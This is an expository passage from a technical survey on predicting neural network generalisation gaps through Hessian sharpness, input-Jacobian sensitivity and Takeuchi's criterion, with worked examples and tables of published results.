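Batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay also change the amount of noise in SGD, so a study that varies all of them may be repeating much the same comparison. This fits the first table fairly well. Sharpness scored high for learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but only 0.15 for dropout, which has a large effect on the gap. The high score for depth does not fit, since depth is not a noise setting.

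### Moving the largest eigenvalue on purpose

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) studied the largest Hessian eigenvalue directly in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They trained each network to 99% training accuracy, so differences in test accuracy are also differences in the generalisation gap.

They first trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates. With batches of 100 images, larger learning rates lowered the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as the flat-minima argument predicts. With batches of 5,000, larger learning rates still lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but they no longer improved test accuracy. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues.

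Raising the batch size and learning rate together, with their ratio fixed, also lowered the eigenvalue. This time test accuracy stayed about the same. SAM reduced the eigenvalue at both batch sizes but improved accuracy only at the smaller one. (In a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network, SAM helped at both.)

Dropout gave the clearest case of lower sharpness accompanying worse generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, dropout probabilities up to 0.2 improved generalisation. Higher probabilities kept lowering the eigenvalue, but a network with a probability of 0.7 generalised worse than one with 0.1. Batch normalisation changed test accuracy considerably but left the eigenvalue about the same at most learning rates.

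*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) confirmed on CIFAR-100 that larger batches led to a larger top eigenvalue. But networks trained with regularisation also tended to have larger eigenvalues, and they generalised better.

Kaur and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other measures of sharpness, such as the trace of the Hessian. They also estimated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue on only part of the training data. Even so, their experiments show that several ordinary methods can lower this eigenvalue without narrowing the generalisation gap.

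### Which definition is right depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a very simple model, the diagonal linear network, to explain why no single definition of sharpness works everywhere. The network predicts a number from an input x as Σ βᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. Multiplying uᵢ by 10 and dividing vᵢ by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, so a sensible measure of sharpness should depend only on the coefficients.

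For suitably standardised inputs, the curvature along uᵢ is vᵢ² and the curvature along vᵢ is uᵢ². Scaling the permitted change in each weight to cancel the effect of rescaling makes both curvatures equal to |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|. Average-case sharpness is then proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|.

The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) have a sum of 1.6 and a maximum of 0.4. The first set is therefore flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. A small sum, which the average-case measure favours, indicates the better solution if only a few inputs actually matter. If all the inputs matter about equally, a small maximum is the better sign.

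The standard adaptive scaling, which uses the size of each weight, replaces the sum with the sum of squares. This is 1 for the first set and 0.64 for the second, so the second set scores as flatter even on average.

The formulas require standardisation that cannot hold exactly when there are fewer examples than coefficients, so the researchers also trained 200 such networks on a problem where 90% of the 200 true coefficients were zero. The suitably scaled trace still came close to the sum of the |βᵢ| and reached a τ of about 0.8 with the test loss, while the plain trace did less well. The researchers could choose the right definition of sharpness only because they knew that the true coefficients were sparse, and nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs or text.

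### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies strengthen the case against using the Hessian alone, though several find that other forms of sharpness predict the generalisation gap well. Cheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison, measuring the gap in loss for between 24 and 58 well-trained networks in each of several settings. They tested adaptive versions of the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue, the average rise in loss after adding noise to every weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's size, and the overall size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The table gives the percentage of pairs of networks that each measure put in the wrong order, where guessing would give 50%.

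| Network | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Rise under large noise | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 13.3 | 25.7 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4 | 59.5 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 55.6 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 5.8 | 10.9 |
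| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8 | 77.3 | 26.6 | 12.0 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 46.3 | 29.1 |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 17.2 |

The trace and the largest eigenvalue each did worse than guessing in six of the eight settings. For the ordinary vision transformer, the trace was wrong so often that reversing its ranking would have made a good predictor. Measuring sharpness with large noise worked much better, which suggests that the curvature at the solution is a poor predictor of the loss further away. Output size beat both Hessian measures in every row. This may be partly because large outputs mean high confidence, which increases the cross-entropy loss on mistakes.

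Cheng and colleagues got their best results by combining two measures, large noise and output size. In seven of the eight settings, the network that was lower on both had the larger generalisation gap in only 1.5% to 12.8% of pairs. These percentages exclude pairs in which the two measures disagree, so they are not comparable with those in the table. In the eighth setting, WideResNet without batch normalisation, the figure was 31.3%, and no combination they tried worked well.

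*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) helps to explain why flatter networks can have larger generalisation gaps. For a correctly classified training example with loss ℓ, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's outputs is 1 − Σpₖ², where the pₖ are the predicted probabilities. This curvature lies between ℓ − ℓ²/2 and 2ℓ. With a probability of 0.9 on the right answer, the loss is 0.105 and the curvature is between 0.18 and 0.19. With a probability of 0.99, both are about a tenth as large. Fitting the training data more closely therefore tends to make a solution flatter, while the lower training loss can widen the gap. In the paper's comparison of Wide ResNets trained with different optimisers, the training loss had a correlation of −0.47 to −0.52 with the gap.

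The same study found that sharpness tracked the generalisation gap when only the batch size changed, as in Keskar and colleagues' experiments, but not when the optimiser changed. At both widths of Wide ResNet, the correlations across optimisers had the wrong sign, but they were too uncertain to rule out zero. The study found no correlation among 20 ResNet20s that differed only in their random seed. With that sample size, it had only an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, so it could have missed a weaker one.

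Results for transformers are also mostly unfavourable to sharpness as a predictor. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) also tested fine-tuned CLIP models, but compared only those trained with the same recipe, so that differences between recipes could not distort the result. Among the models trained with mixup, sharpness again had a negative correlation with the gap. This confirms the earlier CLIP result for the gap itself, but the test is not fully independent because the models came from the same research group's collection.

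Some of the favourable results are easy to discount. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure has a higher τ with the gap than other sharpness measures do, but the measure has an adjustable constant, and the paper plots the value that gave the best correlation. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) compared 24 detectors of synthetic speech and found moderate to strong correlations between sharpness and error on five of six outside datasets. Only some of the detectors were trained with SAM, which lowers both sharpness and error, so the training method could account for much of the correlation. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) links an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue to test scores, but mainly by contrasting the flattest 90% or so of its solutions with the sharp outliers.

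Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, offer stronger support because they intervened on flatness. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later does well on new examples. Relative flatness, a layer-based measure that Petzka helped develop, consistently appeared around when generalisation began. When they pushed networks away from flat solutions, generalisation came later, even on tasks where grokking does not normally happen. This is evidence that flatness affects when a network generalises, but it does not show that flatness can rank finished networks by their generalisation gaps.

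Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, measured sharpness dynamically. Starting from a trained network, they took a short series of SAM-style steps, each based on a small batch of examples, and recorded the sharpness after every step. The results correlated significantly more strongly with generalisation than the best static measure did. The method also flagged overfitted networks and networks with hidden backdoors that static sharpness and test accuracy had missed. One reason they give is that the loss can be flat when averaged over the whole training set but sharp for some examples, which no measure computed from the average loss alone can detect.

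## Sensitivity to inputs

Input sensitivity describes how a network's output responds to a change in the input while the weights stay fixed, whereas curvature describes how the training loss responds to a change in the weights. In the two-weight network a·relu(wx), the output rises by aw for each unit increase in a positive x. This slope is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the two minima with very different Hessian traces. Rescaling the weights in this way never affects input sensitivity, because the rescaled network computes the same function.

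Sharpness and slope are still linked. When this network fits a training example at x = 1, the trace a² + w² is at least 2aw, which is twice the slope. A flat minimum therefore guarantees a small slope, but the slope can also be small at a sharp minimum.

One would expect sensitivity to predict the generalisation gap because new examples resemble training examples without matching them exactly. If a network fits a training image and its output barely changes for inputs close to that image, it should also do well on new images close to it.

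### The Jacobian norm

Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity with the input-output Jacobian J, a matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of the network's probability for class i with respect to input j. In their largest CIFAR-10 experiment, which used the central 24 × 24 pixels of each image in three colour channels, J has 10 rows and 1,728 columns.

The norm ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. To see what it measures, we can add to the input a noise vector Δx whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and the same small variance ε.

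1. The probability of class i changes by about Σⱼ JᵢⱼΔxⱼ.
2. Squaring this and adding up the classes gives Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ JᵢⱼJᵢₖΔxⱼΔxₖ.
3. The average of ΔxⱼΔxₖ is ε when j = k and 0 otherwise.
4. Only the squared entries remain, so the mean squared change in the output is ε‖J‖².

Suppose there are two classes and two inputs, and the rows of J are (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4). Then ‖J‖² is 0.5, and noise with a variance of 0.01 in each input gives a mean squared change of 0.005 in the output. All of this change comes from noise along (0.6, 0.8). Moving the input along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change the output, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 0.6. The norm therefore summarises sensitivity well only if input changes are equally likely in every direction.

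Novak and colleagues averaged the Jacobian norm ‖J‖ over the test images, which requires no labels. This norm measures how steeply the network's output changes with its input. They also shifted each test image sideways in small steps and counted how often a unit switched on or off. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are on, so this count of "transitions" indicates how often the slope changes.

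Sensitivity depends heavily on where in input space one measures it. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST and followed its Jacobian norm along a closed path through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit but stayed about the same along random paths far from any digit. An average over all possible inputs would therefore be a poor measure of sensitivity near real digits.

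### Changing one factor at a time

The researchers next trained pairs of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in one factor:

- true or random labels
- with or without data augmentation (shifted and mirrored images)
- ReLU units or HardSigmoid units, whose output cannot leave the range from 0 to 1
- small batches or the full training set at each update

In all four comparisons, the change that reduced the gap in accuracy also reduced the Jacobian norm. The result for labels matters most here, because parameter counting fails completely in that case. A network that has memorised random labels has to change its output between similar images, which raises the Jacobian norm. The result for ReLU units is less obvious, because one might expect units with a bounded output to make a network less sensitive.

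In the batch-size comparison, the only full-batch method in the search was L-BFGS, which also calculates its steps differently from SGD, so either difference could have caused the effect. This was also the only comparison in which the number of transitions did not follow the generalisation gap.

Few networks trained with augmentation reached 100% accuracy on the original training images, so their generalisation gaps could have been smaller just because they fitted the training data less well. Novak and colleagues ruled this out by checking that every network trained with augmentation had a higher test accuracy than its partner trained without augmentation.

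### Thousands of networks on four datasets

In their main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random combinations of settings, including widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers and five optimisers. They kept 2,160 networks with perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. A smaller experiment covered MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On all four datasets, networks with a higher Jacobian norm tended to have a larger generalisation gap.

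The number of transitions, like the number of weights, did not generally correlate with the generalisation gap. A larger network has more units that can switch, so it has more transitions even if the function it has learned is no more complicated. The Jacobian norm doesn't have this problem, because the dimensions of J depend only on the number of input features and classes.

The study presents these results as scatter plots, without the within-group comparisons that Jiang and colleagues later introduced. The search also varied the initial weights from half to eight times their usual size. Very large initial weights could plausibly make a network both steeper and worse on new data, and a few such settings could produce much of the overall trend. The paired comparisons are better evidence in this respect, though they cover only four factors.

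### Single test images

A predictor that works for whole networks might also identify the images a network is likely to misclassify. Novak and colleagues found that images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

The reason lies in the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores (its logits) into probabilities. Let p be the probability of the correct class. If the logits are about equally steep for every class and image, the row of J for the correct class has a norm roughly proportional to p(1 − p):

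| Probability of the correct class | Loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0099 |

A confident mistake therefore has the same small norm as a confident correct answer. The norm is large where the network's prediction is uncertain, and a network that fits all its training images is usually uncertain only about new ones. Part of the norm's success may come from this uncertainty on the test images rather than from the steepness of the function. The researchers report that the Jacobian of the logits, which leaves out the softmax, predicted test performance less well.

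### Convolutional networks and later tests

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) extended the work to convolutional networks in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* and reached the opposite conclusion about the softmax. They added random noise to every pixel, averaged the resulting changes in the logits over the classes, and measured sensitivity as the variance of that average. They trained most networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and aimed for a training loss below 0.00001, at which point the test loss and the generalisation gap are practically the same.

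Across several families of convolutional networks, the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Some of these networks started from unusually large weights, which probably spread out both quantities and made a high correlation easier to reach. In a comparison of VGG and ResNet models with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlations with test loss were lower:

| Measure | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
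|---|---|---|
| Variance under noise | 0.648 | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.414 | 0.116 |

The measure that had worked best for Novak and colleagues ranked last. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes, which have a high loss but a small Jacobian after the softmax.

The two studies also differ in that Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, which ignores confidence, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted a loss that depends on it. Multiplying all the logits by 2 leaves every predicted label the same, but it quadruples the logits' variance under noise and increases the loss on each confident mistake. A test on MNIST suggests that this difference matters. The sensitivity of the logits had a correlation of 0.96 with test loss but −0.76 with the fraction of wrong labels. After the researchers adjusted each network's confidence to match its accuracy, sensitivity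 still followed the loss, with a correlation of 0.84, but its correlation with the fraction of wrong labels was only 0.09.

Forouzesh and colleagues also give a rough theoretical argument that, if the weights were independent random numbers, the test loss of a network that fits its training data would grow in proportion to the square root of its sensitivity. Trained weights are not independent, and the researchers call the approximation crude, although it matched many of their results well. They add that their measure does not use labels, so it cannot fully account for networks trained on partly random labels.

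*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) defines the "geometric complexity" of a network as the squared norm of the Jacobian of its logits, averaged over a dataset. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) uses this measure to bound the error on new data.

In the newest large test, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both ordinary images and altered ones, such as images with added noise. The measures they studied included the norm of the gradient with respect to the inputs, which is closely related to the Jacobian norm. This norm belongs to a family of gradient-based measures that tended to be more informative about the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on altered images than about the ordinary generalisation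 gap.

They also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest drop on altered images. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst, choosing by input-gradient norm averaged 0.135. Choosing by accuracy on ordinary validation images averaged 0.178, with an overlapping uncertainty range, and random choice averaged 0.394. A measure of how a network responds to noise should do better when the test images contain noise, but performance on such images is not the generalisation gap.

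### Unequal variation in the data

Thomas and colleagues object that the Jacobian norm measures sensitivity as if inputs varied equally in all directions, whereas real data vary more in some than in others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so smooth changes across an image are common and checkerboard patterns are rare. A network can be very sensitive to checkerboard patterns that never appear in its inputs. In the extreme case, if the new data were exact copies of the training data, the generalisation gap would be zero however steep the function was.

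The derivation of the norm assumes that changes in the input are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the mean squared change in the output is Tr(JΣJᵀ), which reduces to ε‖J‖² only when Σ is ε times the identity matrix.

Whitening is a common way to equalise the variation. It makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Suppose a dataset has two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ with a standard deviation of 10 and x₂ with a standard deviation of 1. Whitening then only replaces x₁ with u₁ = x₁/10. Model A predicts x₁ + x₂, and model B predicts 0.1x₁ + 3x₂. To make the same predictions from the whitened inputs, each model needs a coefficient on u₁ ten times as large as its coefficient on x₁.

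| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients, original inputs | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 3 |
| Jacobian norm, original inputs | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| Coefficients, whitened inputs | 10 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Jacobian norm, whitened inputs | 10.05 | 3.16 |

Model B is more sensitive than model A before whitening but less sensitive afterwards. Whitening doesn't change either model's predictions, so their generalisation gaps stay the same. If those gaps differ, one of the two rankings must be wrong. The squared norms after whitening, 101 for A and 10 for B, are the variances of the models' outputs over the dataset, so A's output varies more on realistic inputs.

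"Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets", which proved that rescaling can sharpen any ReLU minimum, also argues that sensitivity to inputs depends on how the inputs are represented. Any invertible preprocessing changes the Jacobian, so its size means little until the choice of input space is justified. The paper notes that shifting an image by a few pixels can move it a long way in pixel space, although it looks almost the same to a person. Sensitivity to independent pixel noise may therefore be a poor guide to sensitivity to the changes that actually occur between photographs.

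Forouzesh and colleagues concede that pixel noise may be unrealistic. They are less worried about the scale of the inputs, because all the networks in a comparison receive the same data. Their reasoning holds if the only change is multiplying every input by the same number, which multiplies all the Jacobian norms by a common factor and preserves their order. It doesn't hold for models A and B, although they also receive the same data. Novak and colleagues standardised their images to mean zero and unit variance, but this doesn't remove the correlations between pixels.

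According to Thomas and colleagues, whitening makes sensitivity appropriate up to a scaling factor. This factor has to include, among other things, the number of training examples. The average of N training inputs differs from the population average by a random amount with covariance Σ/N, so the difference typically shrinks as N grows, while the Jacobian norm of a given function stays the same. Even after whitening, the norm could therefore at best rank networks by their generalisation gap.

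### What the 2018 study did not measure

Novak and colleagues measured derivatives with respect to the inputs and counted transitions between linear regions. They did not compute the Hessian H or the gradient covariance C, the matrices in Takeuchi's criterion, which both come from derivatives with respect to the weights. Later papers sometimes describe the experiments as tests of these matrices. Naganuma and colleagues write that the study found neither H nor C sufficient alone, and both essential. Thomas and colleagues list it among attempts to estimate the gap "using only the curvature".

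The word "curvature" may have contributed to the confusion, because the study compares its transition count to the curvature of the learned function. But this curvature is in input space, and the measure that predicted generalisation was the Jacobian norm, which contains only first derivatives.

Naganuma and colleagues define H as an average over the data, so it depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the two-weight network fits a training example at x = 10 instead of x = 1, every entry of its Hessian is 100 times as large. Yet one of their reasons for needing C is that H does not depend on this distribution. There are good reasons to combine H with C, but this argument and the 2018 experiments do not justify it.

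## Gradient covariance and Takeuchi's criterion

The likely distance between the trained weights and the best ones depends on how much the loss gradient varies across training examples. The gradient covariance C measures this variation, which the Hessian does not show. Takeuchi's criterion (TIC) combines C with the Hessian.

### Three matrices

Every training example has its own loss gradient. At a minimum of the training loss these gradients average to zero, but most of them are not zero individually, because different weights would suit different examples. If gᵢ is the gradient on example i, written as a column, then

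C = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

A diagonal entry of C is the mean squared slope along one weight. An off-diagonal entry shows whether the slopes along two weights tend to have the same sign. (A true covariance subtracts the mean gradient first, which makes no difference at a minimum.)

The Fisher matrix F uses the same formula as C but draws the labels from the model's own predictions. C is therefore often called the "empirical Fisher", which suggests that it approximates F. Thomas and colleagues reject the name and give a simple example in which C and F differ however much data there is. The task is to estimate the mean of a set of points x by minimising the average of ½‖x − w‖² over w.

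- The second derivatives are the same for every point, so H is the identity matrix.
- Up to a constant, this loss is the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction. Points drawn from that model have gradients w − x with variance 1, so F is the identity too.
- C uses the actual points, so at the fitted mean it is the covariance matrix of the data.

Suppose the data come in equal proportions from (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The loss curves equally in every direction, but C has 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal. The fitted mean is much less certain along the first coordinate than along the second, and neither H nor F shows this difference. With 100 points the average gap is (4.5 + 0.5)/100 = 0.05, while Akaike's criterion gives 2/100 = 0.02.

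### When the matrices are equal

F is also a curvature matrix. For a model with one weight and a fixed input, q is the probability of a label, and q′ and q″ are its first and second derivatives with respect to the weight.

1. The loss is −log q, so its gradient is g = −q′/q.
2. Differentiating again gives the curvature, g² − q″/q.
3. Averaging the curvature over labels drawn from the model means multiplying by q and summing, which gives the average of g² minus Σq″.
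4. The probabilities always sum to 1, so Σq″ is 0. The average curvature under the model therefore equals the average squared gradient under the model, which is F.

H averages the curvature over the real labels, and C averages the squared gradient over the same labels. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, C = F = H.

Shoham and colleagues prove the same equality under different conditions. The model must be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the outcomes to which it gives a probability of 0.7 occur. Its errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of the network's output. A calibrated model's probabilities need not be the true ones. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day is calibrated, despite ignoring each day's conditions.

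The matrices can be far apart even when the loss is low. Thomas and colleagues bound the differences between them by the χ² divergence, the sum of (p − q)²/q over the possible labels, where p is the true probability and q the model's. If a label has a true probability of 0.01 and the model gives it 0.0001, the expected loss is only 0.036 above the lowest possible, but the χ² divergence is 0.98. A rare label to which the model gives almost no probability can therefore leave C far from H, even if the model otherwise predicts well.

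H and F agree more often than C and H do. H and F are equal whenever the second derivatives of the loss don't depend on the label, as in logistic regression. Naganuma and colleagues state that H and F are equal in any ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. This is true for the weights of a single layer but not for the whole network, because its output contains products of weights from different layers. For example, suppose the two-weight network a·relu(wx) outputs the log-odds of one of two labels, and that label is correct at x = 1. At w = 1 and a = 0, the off-diagonal entry of H is −½ and that of F is 0. The discrepancy is proportional to the prediction errors, so it is usually small in a well-trained network.

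### From sampling noise to the gap

The derivation of Akaike's criterion treated each direction in weight space separately. In general C and H have different principal directions, so the full calculation needs matrices. Let w* be the weights with the lowest expected loss and ŵ the weights with the lowest training loss. Let H and C be the population Hessian and gradient covariance at w*.

1. At w*, the gradient of the expected loss is zero. The average gradient ḡ over N independent training examples is not exactly zero. It varies from one training set to another with mean 0 and covariance C/N.
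2. Near w*, the gradient of the training loss is about ḡ + H(w − w*). Setting this to zero shows that training moves the weights by δ = ŵ − w* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ.
3. The covariance of this shift is therefore H⁻¹CH⁻¹/N.
4. A shift of δ raises the expected loss by ½δᵀHδ. On average this is ½Tr(H · H⁻¹CH⁻¹)/N, which simplifies to Tr(H⁻¹C)/(2N).
5. The training loss has nearly the same curvature but its lowest point is at ŵ, so moving from w* to ŵ lowers it by ½δᵀHδ, the same average amount.
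6. The weights w* don't depend on the training set, so at w* the training loss and the expected loss are equal on average. The average gap at ŵ is the sum of the rise and the fall:

gap ≈ Tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

Suppose the gradients in the bowl with curvatures 8 and 2 have a variance of 4 in both principal directions, and there are 100 training examples. The average gradient then has a typical error of √(4/100) = 0.2 in each direction.

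| Direction | Curvature | Typical shift | Rise in expected loss | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 8 | 0.2/8 = 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Shallow | 2 | 0.2/2 = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both | | | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

The formula gives the same total, (4/8 + 4/2)/100 = 0.025. Treating the weights a and b separately would instead give (4/5 + 4/5)/100 = 0.016, since each has a curvature of 5 and a gradient variance of 4.

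Leaving out one training example at a time gives the same formula. Removing example i and refitting moves the weights by about H⁻¹gᵢ/N, which raises the loss on that example by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/N. The average increase over all examples is Tr(H⁻¹C)/N. For instance, if the mean of 100 numbers is 5 and one of them is 7, leaving out the 7 lowers the mean by about 0.02 and raises the loss on the 7 from 2 to about 2.04. When N is large, TIC therefore agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, without the need to train the model N times.

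### Takeuchi, Murata and later proofs

Kei Takeuchi published the criterion in Japanese in 1976, and Mervyn Stone noted the same penalty the next year in work on cross-validation. In *Network Information Criterion*, Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994) derived it for neural networks as a way of choosing the number of hidden units. They also extended it to other losses and to training with a penalty on the weights. Thomas and colleagues call the 1994 derivation a rediscovery, although the paper cites Takeuchi on a related point. None of the six steps requires the loss to be a log-likelihood, which matters only for the equality of C and H.

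Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari had already stated the two halves of the gap as separate theorems in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*. As the number of examples grows, the average training loss rises and the average expected loss falls, and both approach the loss at w* at the same rate. The paper also covers SGD with a fixed step size η, which keeps moving around ŵ. For small η, this movement raises both the training loss and the expected loss by about ηc/4 in a direction with gradient variance c, so it leaves the gap unchanged. This result applies only to movement around a single minimum, so SGD noise could still affect which minimum training reaches.

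The formula gives an average over possible training sets, and the gap for a particular training set can differ a lot from it. In the bell-curve example with 100 numbers, the average gap is 0.01, but even at the true centre the training loss varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Murata and colleagues point out that this fluctuation shrinks only like 1/√N, while the gap that TIC estimates shrinks like 1/N. When one model is a special case of another, they share the fluctuation, so it cancels when we compare their scores, but it need not cancel for unrelated models.

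Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection*, identified a gap in the usual textbook proof. The proof shows that the neglected terms are very probably small when N is large, then assumes that their average is small too. This doesn't follow, because a quantity that equals N with probability 1/N and is otherwise 0 has an average of 1, even though it is almost always 0 when N is large. Li and colleagues fill the gap by adding conditions that keep rare, extreme values of the fitted weights from dominating the average. Their proof also covers time series and other weakly dependent data, for which C must include the correlations between the gradients of different examples.

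*Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models* (2025) reaches the same 1/N term by a different method, taken from statistical physics. Its version also allows the loss function used on new data to differ from the one used in training. Both proofs still assume that H can be inverted.

### Akaike's criterion as a special case

If C = H, then H⁻¹C is the d × d identity matrix. Its trace is d, so TIC becomes d/N, which is Akaike's criterion.

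Statisticians therefore often describe Tr(H⁻¹C) as an effective number of parameters. This can mislead, because the trace can exceed d. In the example with four groups of points, the model has two weights and the trace is 5. If all the points were ten times closer to the mean, H would stay the same and the trace would be 0.05. The effective dimensionality of Maddox and colleagues depends only on the Hessian, so it would be the same in both cases.

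### More curvature, smaller gap

TIC contains the inverse of the Hessian, so if the gradient covariance stays the same, doubling the curvature everywhere halves the gap. This is the opposite of what the flat-minima argument predicts. The second and fourth steps of the derivation show why. Doubling the curvature halves the distance between ŵ and w*. The rise in loss is proportional to the curvature and to the square of this distance, so it doubles because of the curvature and falls by a factor of four because of the distance, which halves it overall.

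The sketch of two loss surfaces a fixed distance apart leaves out the first of these effects. Naganuma and colleagues write that sharp directions may be harmless if the gradient varies little along them, and that flat directions can hurt generalisation if it varies a lot.

When the goal is to recover the weights themselves and C = H, the mean squared error of the estimated weights is Tr(H⁻¹)/N. A-optimality, a classical rule in experimental design, therefore selects experiments that make Tr(H⁻¹) small, which, as Shoham and colleagues note, means looking for a sharp minimum.

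Flatness can still accompany a small gap, because real networks differ in gradient variance as well as in curvature. The table shows how much a single direction contributes to the gap, with 100 training examples, for several ways its gradient variance c could depend on its curvature h.

| Gradient variance | Curvature 2 | Curvature 8 | Smaller gap when |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4 | 0.020 | 0.005 | sharp |
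| c = h | 0.010 | 0.010 | no difference |
| c = h, with weight decay λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.009 | flat |
| c = h²/4 | 0.005 | 0.020 | flat |

In the last row, gradients vary so much more between examples at sharp minima that this outweighs the reduction in the gap from higher curvature. Sharpness would then predict the gap well, but only because it correlates with the gradient covariance C.

Shoham and colleagues study the case in the weight-decay row. The penalty adds λ to the curvature h in each direction but leaves the gradient variance c unchanged, so each direction contributes c/(N(h + λ)) to the gap. If c = h, the total over all directions is the soft rank of H divided by N, apart from an error that shrinks as λ does. The soft rank rises with curvature, so flatter solutions have smaller gaps, but the trace of H is still a poor predictor of the gap. With λ = 0.01, raising the largest eigenvalue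 from 100 to 200 adds 100 to the trace but only 0.00005 to the soft rank.

When C is proportional to H, with C = αH, the factor α matters as much as the curvature does. Thomas and colleagues found the two matrices nearly proportional in small trained networks, with C the larger. According to Shoham and colleagues, α in classification is roughly the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by the uncertainty that those probabilities express. Consider two classifiers that choose between two labels and are right 90% of the time. One gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.99. These are the gradient variance and curvature with respect to the log-odds:

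| Confidence | Gradient variance | Curvature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.0099 | 9.9 |

The overconfident classifier is nine times flatter, but its ratio is ten times as high. The derivation does not strictly apply to it, because weights that gave less confident predictions would have a lower expected loss. Still, the example suggests why flatter networks had larger generalisation gaps in several experiments. Confidence reduces the curvature but leaves the gradients on misclassified examples large.

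### Noisy targets in the two-weight network

For the network f(x) = a·relu(wx), we can calculate the gap exactly and compare it with every predictor. Suppose all N training examples have x = 1 and targets equal to 1 plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The loss is half the squared error.

1. Training finds weights for which aw equals the average target, ȳ. The variance of ȳ is σ²/N.
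2. On new data, the expected loss is half the noise variance plus half the squared error of ȳ. On average this is ½σ²(1 + 1/N).
3. The average training loss is half the spread of the targets around their own mean, or ½σ²(1 − 1/N).
4. The average gap is the difference, σ²/N.

TIC requires H and C at the best weights, where aw = 1. H has a² and w² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. The gradient on an example is its prediction error times (a, w), where a is the slope along w and w is the slope along a. The mean squared error at these weights is σ², so C = σ²H. H has no inverse because the loss is constant along the curve aw = 1. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts H only in the direction in which the loss curves, which gives Tr(H⁺C) = σ². TIC is then σ²/N, which is exactly the average gap.

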